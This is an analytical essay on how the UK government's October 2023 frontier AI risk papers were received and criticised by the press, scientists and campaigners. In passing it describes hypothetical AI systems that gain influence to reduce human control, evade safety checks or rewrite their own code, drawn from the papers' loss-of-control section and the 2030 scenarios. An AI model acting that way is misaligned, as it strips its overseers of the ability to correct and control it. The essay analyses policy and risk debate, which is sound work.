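# Reception and critique of the UK's 2023 frontier AI risk assessments

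## What were the British papers, and what did they claim?

In October 2023 the UK government published three papers on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. They were background reading for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting the government was about to host at Bletchley Park. Researchers, journalists, campaigners and parliamentarians soon responded. Some called the papers alarmist or speculative. Some were glad to see a government write openly about extreme risks, and others thought it had neglected the harms that AI was already causing. Many of these judgements were about something other than the papers.

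The papers can reasonably be dated to either 25 or 26 October 2023. The UK government's publication page, *Frontier AI* (2023), is dated 25 October, but the government announced the papers on 26 October in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, to accompany a speech by Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, at the Royal Society in London.

### The three documents

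The main paper is the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), from here on the discussion paper. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) produced it, and eight outside experts commented on a draft. The main text ends at the top of page 29 of the 45-page PDF, and the rest is a glossary and 279 notes. The subtitle is "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", and DSIT more or less concluded that such research is needed. It proposed no laws. DSIT stated on the second page that the text "does not represent a policy position" of the government or the views of the reviewers.

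*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) is a 132-paragraph paper by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence. It draws on published research and on conversations with more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Its best-known part is a set of five scenarios for 2030. In one, progress stalls and investors lose interest; in another, a company launches a system that seems able to do almost any intellectual task. GO-Science wrote that "scenarios are not predictions", and it deliberately left out largely pleasant futures because it wanted policymakers to test their ideas against difficult ones. The paper is marked "Not a statement of government policy". A fuller account of the scenarios, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), became Annex C in April 2025.

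The shortest of the three is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. It covers only about the next 18 months and excludes military uses. The press release credits Annex A to GO-Science but gives no author for Annex B. Sunak described the package as including "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities", but Annex B describes intelligence assessments as just one of several sources, along with new and existing research, expert opinion and open sources. Its central judgement is that by 2025 generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. Within that judgement, it makes specific forecasts about cyber attacks, fraud, disinformation and weapons.

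### Frontier AI and the three kinds of risk

All three papers define frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many different kinds of task and match or surpass the best models of the day. In late 2023 this chiefly meant large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text by predicting the next word. DSIT named the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. Because the definition depends on the best models available at the time, a model at the frontier in 2023 would be far from it in 2026.

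DSIT excluded powerful but narrow systems from the main paper. Its examples were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. Annex B fits this scheme a little awkwardly because it covers generative AI, meaning any system that creates new content. That definition includes image generators such as DALL·E 3, even though the main paper excludes them.

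The web version of the discussion paper, which the government titled *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, has the same three risk headings as the PDF, with about three pages under each.

DSIT first discussed societal harms: a degraded information environment, in which people can no longer tell what to believe, along with disruption to jobs, and bias. The second category was misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to get help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or run disinformation campaigns. The last was loss of control, which DSIT said could happen in two ways. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheap, or because competitors are doing it, until taking the decisions back becomes too hard. Or the systems might act to gain influence and reduce human control, either because a malicious person instructed them to or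 because training had left them with goals that nobody intended. Handing over decisions makes it easier for systems to take control, since a system that already runs something important has less control left to gain by force or trickery.

Before these headings, DSIT included several pages on what it called cross-cutting risk factors. For instance, developers had no settled way to test whether a model was safe, and competition gave them little reason to spend money on finding out. This section is important to the case for more research, because without proper tests nobody can say with much confidence how large the other risks are.

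### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

The most quoted claim in the package comes from the executive summary of Annex A. GO-Science wrote that, given the uncertainty, "there is insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". (A misaligned system pursues its objective in ways its makers did not intend.) GO-Science added that many experts "see this as highly unlikely", and that for it to happen, AI systems would have to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and stop people from switching them off. The claim does not appear in the discussion paper, whose main text uses neither "existential" nor "extinction".

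GO-Science gave a longer version in paragraphs 86 to 88, with small differences. "Misused" is no longer among the conditions, and the doubters now see a risk "with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". GO-Science added that other experts worried that nobody can independently test hypothetical future capabilities, and that attention might drift from more immediate and certain risks. The conditions are also more concrete. A model would first need some control over systems such as weapons or financial systems, and would then have to manipulate them while defeating human countermeasures. A note defines existential risk as "human extinction or societal collapse", which is broader than the usual meaning of extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, because a society can recover from collapse.

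The famous sentence asserts very little. It describes the state of the evidence in 2023 and gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million could agree with it as readily as someone who put it at one in three. This makes it very hard to refute, because a critic would need evidence strong enough to rule catastrophe out. It also makes the sentence easy to mistake for a forecast, especially when a newspaper prints it without the two sentences that follow. A few paragraphs earlier in the same paper, GO-Science had written that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

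### How the papers expressed doubt

In the discussion paper, DSIT handled uncertainty mostly by reporting that experts disagree. It wrote that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely and that many thought it a real possibility, but it did not say how many held each view or which view had the better case. DSIT described the idea as "contested" in the section's opening summary and ended the section, on page 28, by stating that catastrophic loss of control "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

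Annex B's forecasts use the probability yardstick, a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. According to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence developed the first version in the early 2000s, and analysts across the British intelligence community now use an updated one.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
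| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The official guidance, the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, says that likelihoods are given in words, each with a numerical range behind it, because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a bare percentage would look more precise than it is. The ranges can still surprise an ordinary reader. When the government wrote in Annex B that the pace of AI development was "unlikely" to slow before 2025, it meant there was roughly a 25 to 35 per cent chance of a slowdown.

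The yardstick also covers only part of Annex B. Many of the sentences rely on "can" or "could". For example, the annex says that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", but "could" has no numerical probability attached. The guidance presents the yardstick as a remedy for such wording, which suggests a judgement without stating it.

GO-Science reprinted the scale at the end of Annex A, where "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 per cent. If the phrase has that meaning in the passage on existential risk, many experts were putting the chance of an existential threat at 10 to 20 per cent. GO-Science probably did not mean this, since it was passing on the opinions of outside experts, and the longer version used the phrase "very low likelihood", which is not on the scale. But it did not tell readers which of its probability words were technical terms and which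 were plain English.

### Five targets

Someone who commented on "the government's AI report" that week could have meant the discussion paper, Annex A, Annex B, Sunak's speech, or the summit. These differ in ways that matter to the criticism.

The speech was the most dramatic of the five. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called the papers "a stark warning" and read out a public statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. DSIT had quoted the same statement in an endnote. Sunak also said "I don't want to be alarmist", and that people need not lose sleep over this risk. The summit had a narrower focus than the papers. According to the press release, it would centre on misuse and loss of control and "also include discussions" of effects on society such as bias and election disruption. Societal harms are the first of the discussion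 paper's three headings, so the criticism that they were slighted could be fair to make of the summit's agenda but not of the paper.

Many comments mixed up the five. The headline of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of scientists' comments for journalists, attributes the discussion paper to GO-Science, while a footnote to the first comment, by Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI, correctly attributes it to DSIT. In the same collection, Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, objected to the use of AI to catch benefit fraud, an example from the speech. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge complained of "a summit that does not further conversations most people worry about". Both complaints may be fair, but neither is about anything in the papers.

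Newspapers did much the same. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* described the papers as Government Office for Science documents that drew on UK intelligence, but GO-Science wrote Annex A, and it was Annex B that drew on intelligence. City AM, a London business paper, ran the headline "No10: We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity", although GO-Science had marked the text as not being a statement of policy. City AM also attributed the words "highly unlikely" to experts inside GO-Science, while Annex A attributes that view to "many experts". Some criticism that readers might connect with the papers came before the speech that launched them. Computer Weekly reported on a panel at the Royal Society on 25 October whose members said that talk of existential risk was drawing attention from present harms, but they were speaking of a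 general emphasis among government, developers and the media.

### Evidence and framing

Comments on the papers themselves are of two kinds. An evidence criticism is an objection that a factual claim is false, unsupported or badly sourced. A framing criticism is an objection to what the papers selected, named, ordered or stressed, or to whom the government consulted. Later events can confirm or refute an evidence criticism, but they are much less useful for judging a framing criticism, because someone can make one while accepting every fact in the papers.

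Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, gave an example of the first sort in the Science Media Centre collection. He argued that part of the fear of advanced AI rests on "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear in larger models but not smaller ones, without anyone designing them in. His team had attributed these to memory, skill with language, and the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. He concluded that language models showed no emergent reasoning, and that developers could release them without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities. Experiments can test this claim about how the models work. DSIT had cited his team's research and written that the interpretation of sudden new capabilities "is contested".

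Kerry McInerney, who studies AI ethics at the University of Cambridge, made the second sort of criticism. She asked that bias and misinformation not be "pushed to the side as mere 'social harms'". She objected to the label and the low rank it seemed to imply, without disputing any fact. Even here, her target is uncertain. The discussion paper uses the heading "societal harms". "Social harms" appears on the publication page, but Sunak had spoken that day of "social harms like bias and misinformation", and she was most likely answering him.

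## Were the papers alarmist, as some headlines suggested?

The papers were mostly not alarmist, although Annex A gave its critics some grounds for the charge. Some news articles were more frightening than the papers themselves, and headlines were often more frightening still.

### What happened to the caveats

Reporters who quoted GO-Science's sentence about an existential threat left out the next one, that many experts "see this as highly unlikely", less often than one might expect. City AM included "highly unlikely" in its article, though not in its headline. In *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers*, written for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Stickings (2023) quoted the more dismissive wording from the body of Annex A, "very low likelihood and few plausible routes". The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* includes the same words.

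The PA news agency's explainer *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* (Landi, 2023), which the Independent carried, was less careful. It quoted the caveat as "many experts see this as unlikely", omitting "highly". On the probability yardstick, that omission would raise the estimate from 10–20 per cent to 25–35 per cent. But GO-Science probably meant the phrase as plain English, and Landi followed it immediately with Sunak's assurance that nobody needed to lose sleep.

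City AM mistook a lack of evidence for a finding about what AI could do. It reported that AI, if misused, "could have the potential to wipe out the human race". GO-Science had written only that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, which it defined to include societal collapse as well as extinction.

Wired is the oddest case because it ran a headline about nightmares above a milder account of loss of control than DSIT had given. The story, read here in AIPressRoom's copy, *The UK Lists Top Nightmare AI Scenarios Ahead of Its Big Tech Summit*, opens with deadly bioweapons and AI models escaping human control. Wired quoted DSIT's statement that many experts think the likelihood of losing control is very low. It left out the next sentence, in which DSIT reported that many others consider it a real possibility, and one that could be permanent and catastrophic. The "scenarios"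 in the headline are risks from the discussion paper, and the story does not describe the actual scenarios in Annex A. Joe White, the UK's technology envoy to the US, told Wired that the government had not meant the paper as a "shopping list" of the bad things people could do.

The most scornful piece was Gizmodo's *This AI Threat Summit Is a Doomer's Paradise*. Its headline is about the summit, but Gizmodo also described the discussion paper as "filled with bangers", including "a manipulative evil AI love interest". This refers to a passage about a companion chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that had quickly won its users' trust. One user claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships", and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) remarked that such intimacy might be useful for manipulating people. The chatbot was real, but DSIT did not call it evil, and had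 written just before this that AI abilities of this kind were "not sufficient to pose significant risks" at the time.

Gizmodo also thought that "frontier AI" meant only future, more powerful systems, and it promised readers a selection of "disaster-laden AI predictions". The BBC made nearly the same mistake by shortening the definition. It quoted ministers as describing systems that "exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models", where the government had written "match or exceed". Omitting "match or" made the term seem to cover only systems nobody had built yet, when it also covered the models behind ChatGPT.

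### Scenarios read as forecasts

City AM reported the scenarios less faithfully than the caveats. It combined phrases from four of the five scenarios, presented most of them as things that researchers "warn" of, and left out much of the surrounding story. It did tell readers that the scenarios were "plausible" futures, and it usually wrote "could" rather than "will".

| What City AM reported | Its source in Annex A | What the scenario adds |
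|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks "significantly more frequent and severe", and terrorists seeking bioweapons | Scenario 1, "Unpredictable advanced AI" | Developers have just released powerful open-source systems with few safeguards |
| A "net reduction in jobs" | Scenario 2, "AI disrupts the workforce" | The losses are in affected sectors and may be temporary |
| An "unemployment crisis" | Scenario 3, "AI 'Wild West'" | People have begun to fear one, while new industries partly make up for lost jobs |
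| Shorter working hours and progress on health | Scenario 4, "Advanced AI on a knife edge" | A new system may be able to get round its safety checks |

None of the five scenarios contains an unemployment crisis. City AM combined job losses from one scenario and a phrase about people's fears from another in a single sentence. GO-Science later wrote that the real future would probably contain elements of all five, so mixing them is not absurd, but City AM's readers could not tell which events depended on which assumptions.

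The shorter working hours that City AM introduced as "more positive modelling" come from the scenario with the most powerful AI system. Stickings took a warning of "catastrophic consequences" from the same scenario, which is set in 2030. In Annex A, fictional researchers hold the opinion that these consequences could follow if AI learns to evade checks or rewrite its own code; the text calls them "some researchers".

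Annex B did contain real forecasts. The marketing trade publication Decision Marketing covered it under a gloomy headline, *Govt paints grim picture of future as AI Summit looms*, but the article led with cyber attacks, fraud and declining trust in online content, all of which the government had written about. The BBC led with much the same risks. It reported that generative AI could help terrorists assemble knowledge about chemical or biological attacks, but also that they would face obstacles. Neither the BBC nor Stickings mentioned the annex's central judgement, that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. That is probably the most reassuring sentence in Annex B, though it is not very newsworthy.

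### Why the scenarios are so dark

GO-Science built the scenarios to be uncomfortable and explained its method in a 2024 follow-up. It began with 27 uncertainties about the future of AI and grouped them into five: how capable the systems are, who owns and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate. For each of the five, it wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030, such as higher or lower capability, which gave 32 possible combinations. GO-Science removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and experts then voted to help pick a final five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The aim was not to pick the five most probable futures, so the number of grim scenarios does not indicate how likely a grim future is.

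Two further choices made the set of scenarios more pessimistic. GO-Science wrote them "policy off", meaning that the British government introduces no new measures in any of them, so that officials could test how well a proposed law would hold up in each. It also left out every future that was "largely benign or favourable", on the grounds that most of the experts it consulted thought policy intervention was necessary to mitigate the risks comprehensively.

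Leaving out new policies makes sense for a planning exercise, but the reason for leaving out benign futures is weaker. Even if only new policies could deal with the risks comprehensively, a future without them need not be bad on the whole. AI might turn out fairly useful, with problems that existing laws and ordinary commercial caution handle well enough. None of the five scenarios describes this future. The closest is the one in which AI disappoints, where most people feel indifferent to it, investors move on, and some people still fall victim to misuse. GO-Science built a disputed judgement into its method by leaving out the mild future, so the scenarios cannot count as evidence for that judgement.

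The word "plausible" is also a little awkward, because every scenario assumes that the government takes no new action. In the follow-up, GO-Science wrote that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030 to steer towards a better future. Officials would not be misled, since they know the scenarios leave out what they might do, but a newspaper reader might be.

The scenarios are less bleak individually than as a set. GO-Science scored each from 1 to 5 on the five uncertainties, and three scenarios get a 4 or a 5 for safety. Scores for international cooperation are low, with none above 3. No scenario contains a machine takeover or an attack with mass casualties. In the worst one, cyber attacks are frequent and severe, and intelligence services are starting to notice terrorists trying to make bioweapons. It also has a run of rapid scientific discoveries. In the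 scenario where AI disappoints, slow progress gives safety researchers time for several breakthroughs.

The design of the scenarios justifies a small part of the charge of alarmism, mainly because of how GO-Science presented it. GO-Science explained that the scenarios were not predictions and that it had deliberately excluded benign outcomes, but only in Annex A, about seventy paragraphs in. The executive summary mentions only "5 plausible scenarios for AI in 2030" for testing policies, so a journalist on a deadline could easily have missed the exclusion. GO-Science published a sketch of a positive future, separate from the five scenarios, in January 2024, but by then the summit was over and the newspapers had moved on to other stories.

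### The case for the charge

A critic could argue from the papers' own text that they were alarmist. In the introduction to the discussion paper, DSIT acknowledged that some experts thought the risks overstated, but said the paper "focuses on evidence for risks". In the conclusion it wrote, "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". A sceptic could fairly complain that a government that sets out to collect evidence on one side, and recommends action whatever the probability, is unlikely to find that the danger is small. The same complaint could be made about Annex A, because the good outcomes were taken out of its scenarios.

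Tayyar Madabushi, whose work on emergent abilities DSIT cited, argued in the Science Media Centre collection that talk of an existential threat was preventing people from adopting useful technology. He thought it would be premature to regulate in response to a threat that researchers disagreed about so much.

Many people in computing shared his doubts. In July 2023, three months before the papers, the British professional body BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, published an open letter against what it called "AI doom". The letter begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" (BCS, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*). More than 1,370 people signed it, according to Fortune (2023). They included professors of computing and engineering and, according to BCS, the chief executive of the think tank Demos. None of them ran a major AI company, according to the BBC's *More than 1,300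 experts call AI a force for good*, so they probably knew less than the companies did about unreleased models, but they also had less to gain from making those models sound powerful.

The letter predates the papers, so it was not a verdict on them. BCS was responding to a wider mood after technology leaders called in March for a pause in developing powerful AI. Still, its position is closer to Annex A's than it looks. BCS wrote that AI would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". GO-Science attached the opposite conditions to the threat it described, which would arise only if people misused AI or failed to align or control it. They disagree about the start of the letter, where BCS made the bolder claim by flatly denying the threat, while GO-Science had said only that nobody could rule it out.

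More than 1,300 people signed the letter, so this was a respectable opinion, but their signatures are not evidence about what future systems will do. One signatory, Richard Carter, the founder of an AI cybersecurity company, told the BBC that the idea was "too far-fetched" and not yet feasible. That is a claim about the technology of 2023, and DSIT would have agreed with it. The letter also called for "fully resourced regulation", which is more than DSIT proposed.

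The rest of the discussion paper is the best evidence against the charge. DSIT said that it would focus on evidence for risks, but it included much that points the other way. It described the effect of current systems on biological and chemical security as "still limited", and judged that they gave hackers only limited help. It wrote that AI agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. It reported surveys and forecasts that gave human-level AI a better than 10 per cent chance by 2035, but added that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect it within twenty years. Someone trying to frighten the public would have left that out. Calling for research "regardless of likelihood" is also less unreasonable than it sounds, because research is how a government would find out the likelihood. The phrase would be a poor guide to anything more expensive, or to choosing which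 risk to study first.

DSIT also put one danger above the others, an "overarching risk" that AI would lose people's trust, or stop deserving it, and that they would then permanently miss out on its benefits. This is close to Tayyar Madabushi's worry that fear would keep people from using AI. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023), a comment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, compared DSIT's statement with the "eye-watering risks" in Sunak's speech. Gill thought the Prime Minister still had work to do to reconcile his optimism with his fears.

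The sentence does little to settle the question, however. DSIT gave no source for it and, although it later discussed trust in news and digital services, gave this supposedly overarching risk no section of its own. The word "permanently" is also hard to defend, because people have distrusted many technologies and later changed their minds. If anything in the introduction is alarmist, it may be the claim that people could lose the benefits of AI for good.

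Experts disagreed about how alarming the papers were. Rachel Coldicutt, who works on the social impact of technology and thought the summit put too much weight on future risks, told the BBC that the papers were "moderating" some of the fervour. She saw a gap between "the political position and the actual technical one". Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought that the speech and the discussion paper both shifted away from existential risk towards misuse. Armstrong of Aligned AI read the same paper as making "the bold claim that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity". The page he cited discusses systems with unintended goals that might reduce human control, and he added the destruction of humanity himself. Armstrong, whose company works on this problem, was not criticising the paper, so headline writers were not the only people who made it sound more dramatic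 than it was.

### The speech

Sunak supplied some of the most frightening language in the coverage. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, published in the British political magazine the Spectator, Heale (2023) suggested nicknaming him "Dr Doom", to go with "Dr Death", the name one scientist had given him during the Covid pandemic. The article is about his speech and does not mention the papers.

The Independent also took its extinction headline from the speech, but changed the meaning. In the statement Sunak read out, experts called for reducing the risk of extinction to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is a claim about what governments should work on. The Independent's headline compared the size of the risks, putting extinction by AI "on same scale" as the other two, and Stickings similarly wrote of dangers "on a par with" them. A person could sign the original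 statement while thinking extinction by AI is much less likely than another pandemic.

Even the speech was more qualified than the nickname suggests. Sunak placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he was less cautious than GO-Science about whom to believe. He argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of the risks. GO-Science had pointed out in Annex A that these companies need investors to think their models are powerful, and that such incentives were "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". It was writing about claims that human-level AI was near, but the point applies to warnings too, since a warning that a model is dangerously powerful also tells investors that it is powerful.

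## Who welcomed the papers, and what did they find lacking?

Several scientists welcomed the papers, though nearly all had complaints. Some thought the papers were a good summary of the research, and others were glad to see a government take extreme risks seriously. Some campaigners wanted a much stronger statement. The most common complaint, shared by people who disagreed about almost everything else, was that the government had described grave dangers and then declined to legislate against them.

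### Praise for the contents

Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the papers "do a good job of synthesising the literature" on language models and their risks. She disclosed that she had "consulted for the GO science report", most likely meaning GO-Science's Annex A, so she was partly praising work she had helped with. However, she did not share all of the report's concerns, and thought extinction caused by superintelligent systems was far less likely than disruption to jobs.

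Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey called the discussion paper "a good summary of the state of AI". But he thought the government should be careful about mixing talk of an existential threat with talk of economic opportunity, and that it needed to be clear on both.

Both compliments are about how fairly the literature is represented. A paper can summarise a field accurately and still be wrong if the field is wrong, so neither comment does much to settle whether the risks are real.

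Nicole Wheeler, the Birmingham microbiology researcher, went further and said that the risks in the paper "are not over-hyped". DSIT had cited a report of hers on biological attacks that use AI, so she had a stake in the subject as well as expertise. She was pleased with the government's framing of the issue, but thought specialised biology models were more dangerous for now than frontier AI.

The firmest endorsement came from Australia, though it was of the concerns behind the summit rather than of the papers. In *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) asked whether the risks of misuse and loss of control were speculative, and answered that the summit's concerns were "well-supported by evidence and science". Their recommendations, written the day after the government announced the papers, did not discuss the papers and contradicted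 them on two points. They held that the models behind ChatGPT were not capable enough to count as frontier AI, whereas DSIT had used those models as an example of it. They also said that existing frontier models were "proven to be capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic", a stronger claim than DSIT's judgement that current systems had only a limited effect on biological security.

Caetano and Simpson-Young explained how AI might lose the public's trust, which DSIT had left out. They pointed to Chernobyl and Fukushima, after which many countries halted or phased out nuclear power, and suggested that an AI catastrophe could provoke a similar backlash. The comparison makes a long period of distrust believable, though not a permanent one, since plenty of countries still build reactors.

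### Why official recognition mattered

People who had argued for years that AI might cause human extinction were used to British officials treating the idea as a distraction. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, gives several examples. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". In 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks". Boris Johnson raised the subject at the United Nations in 2019, when he was Prime Minister, but he spoke of "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", and no policy immediately followed.

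Even a passing government mention of existential risk was news at the time. Earlier in 2023 the government published an account of a meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of AI companies, which listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Someone posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users are concerned about extinction, under the title *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. That October, the government announced its first official report on the risks of frontier AI, and Sunak, speaking at the Royal Society, quoted a statement about extinction.

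Häberli (2023) posted *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* on the same forum. One reader replied with the reaction of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks. The Observatory called the speech "the first real recognition of existential risk by a world leader". It was even happier with the journalists. ITV had asked Sunak whether the world should at least slow AI down long enough to understand it, and Sky News had asked whether he would back a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual task. The Observatory thought the next step was "convincing answers".

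That praise was for the speech, but it helps explain why a cautious official document could please people with drastic views. Once a government has put a risk in writing, reporters and members of parliament can ask what the government is doing about it.

### What a stronger statement would have conceded

Campaigners for drastic action had already set a standard for the summit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a paper from the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, described three possible results: insufficient, adequate and excellent. Its "adequate" result is a useful measure of how far the government was from people who wanted more, although the paper was about the summit rather than the government's papers.

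| What an "adequate" summit would accept | What the government wrote in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Continued development of frontier AI poses an extinction risk | Annex A: there is too little evidence to rule out an existential threat. Discussion paper: no mention of extinction in the main text |
| Governments must quickly limit further scaling, the building of ever larger AI systems | No limits proposed |
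| Developers must prove that very advanced systems are safe before they build or release them | Developers have no settled way to test whether a model is safe |
| An international regime for frontier AI is a priority | Governments, universities, companies and civil society should work together |

Only the first row is a fair test of the papers, because they were not meant to set policy. In that row, Miotti's claim is much stronger than GO-Science's. He opened by stating flatly that advanced AI "poses an extinction risk to humanity", and for evidence he relied heavily on what prominent people had said. Hundreds of experts had signed the statement that Sunak read out, the researcher Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn of the danger, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10 to 25 per cent. This shows that well-informed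 people were worried, but not how likely extinction is, so GO-Science's weaker sentence fits the evidence better.

The summit's own declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic harm but did not mention extinction, so by Miotti's standard it fell short as well.

Miotti had a better argument about the burden of proof. He wanted frontier AI to follow the same rule as nuclear power, where a company that wants to build a reactor has to show that it is safe, and the regulator doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. Under that rule, a developer would have to stop if there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, as GO-Science wrote in its most famous sentence. The government concluded from the same sentence only that more research was needed.

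Nobody can yet pass Miotti's test. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from known physics and decades of records, but Miotti acknowledged that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they do, his rule amounts to a ban on any system large enough to fall under it. He would probably accept this, because he also proposed a cap on training at 10^24 computing operations, about the scale of ChatGPT, with a single international laboratory allowed to go above it. Companies could not have trained anything much bigger than a product that millions of people were already using. Whether someone finds that limit acceptable or absurd will probably depend on how likely they think catastrophe is.

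### Acting before there is evidence of harm

Wheeler made a more moderate case for acting early. "We can't afford to wait until we've seen evidence of harm", she wrote, and she wanted safeguards in place well before anyone was certain that superintelligence was near.

Her comment is short, but her reasoning was probably that governments have to start work on safeguards before they are sure of the danger. Safeguards take time to design, agree on and enforce, and she thought governments were already behind on the ordinary harms of AI. Meanwhile, companies keep releasing systems, and some releases cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can add guardrails to the copies or track who uses them. If a government waits for the first serious harm, the dangerous model may already be on thousands of computers while its safeguards are still years away.

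Wheeler left some of the premises unstated, and a little algebra brings them out. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and L the loss if nothing prevents it. Let r be the share of that loss that a safeguard would avert, and q the chance that a clear warning comes early enough to build the safeguard then. When p is small, building the safeguard now is better than waiting if it costs less than about

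p × (1 − q) × r × L

Suppose p is 1 per cent, there is an even chance of a timely warning, and the safeguard would avert half of the loss. It is then worth paying up to 0.25 per cent of the loss. If p is one in a million, that limit is ten thousand times smaller.

So the argument needs a probability. Someone who thinks p is negligible can agree with Wheeler about slow governments and irreversible releases and still refuse to pay for costly safeguards. Her partial answer was that many of the other risks "have already been demonstrated today". That works for fraud or cyber attacks, but not for superintelligence, for which she gave no estimate. The argument may also prove too much. If L is the death of everyone, almost any safeguard looks worthwhile for almost any p above zero, including safeguards against made-up dangers.

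Sceptics need evidence too. To justify rejecting cheap precautions against an enormous loss, they must be confident that the danger is extremely unlikely, not merely doubtful.

Two sceptics replied to the speech on the same day in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023). Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, argued that extrapolation often gives results "no better than random", and he doubted that much could be gained from thinking about long-term risks without data. His argument is a weak reason to think p is low, because a bad forecast can be too optimistic as easily as too pessimistic. It is a stronger reason to doubt r, since safeguards designed for systems nobody can foresee may not work. Tarassenko suggested studying the failures of current systems, such as driverless taxis in San Francisco, and applying the lessons later, which Wheeler could have accepted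 as a first step.

Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, called existential fears "misplaced" because AI was several stages of development away from such power and had no credible path to sentience. Neither of DSIT's two routes to loss of control requires sentience, and the number of stages left is a poor guide to the time left unless one knows how long each will take. But Holweg did want companies to show, before launch, that AI systems that decide who gets access to finance or education conform to the rules. He supported acting before harm occurred when he thought it likely, so he disagreed with Wheeler about probability, not the principle of acting early.

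Wheeler warned against waiting for evidence of harm, but testing can provide evidence of danger earlier, for example by showing that a model would help with a cyber attack before anyone uses it for one. Good testing raises q, the chance of a timely warning, so her argument supports DSIT's call for research, and the AI Safety Institute that Sunak announced in his speech, at least as well as it supports new laws.

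Miotti did not trust tests to catch dangerous abilities. He pointed out that testers would need a complete list of such abilities and a reliable way to detect each one, and that neither existed. The discussion paper gives him some support, because in it the UK government acknowledged that researchers and users frequently discover abilities that tests before release had missed. Testing gives some protection, but a government that relies on it alone risks learning of a dangerous ability too late.

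### "Not to rush to regulate"

In his speech, Sunak said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He called it a point of principle to encourage innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Harish Tayyar Madabushi, who rejected the idea of an existential threat, found this comforting. Many others did not, though their complaint was, strictly speaking, about the speech and the government's policy, not the papers.

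Kieran Zucker, who works on health data at the University of Leeds, made the complaint most directly in the Science Media Centre collection. He said the government planned to identify problems over time "without any actual mechanism to limit their potential harm". Sunak had said that AI companies should not mark their own homework, but Zucker thought he seemed content to let them continue. Zucker also saw a contradiction in promoting wide use of the tools while admitting that nobody knew how safe they were.

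Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, did not think existential risks were imminent, but he wanted work on regulation to start at once. He reasoned that governments should begin negotiating early because international agreements are hard to reach. In the meantime, he thought, even unenforceable guidelines would give companies an idea of what sort of law to expect. His argument is structured much like Wheeler's, except that the slow process in Cohn's is diplomacy.

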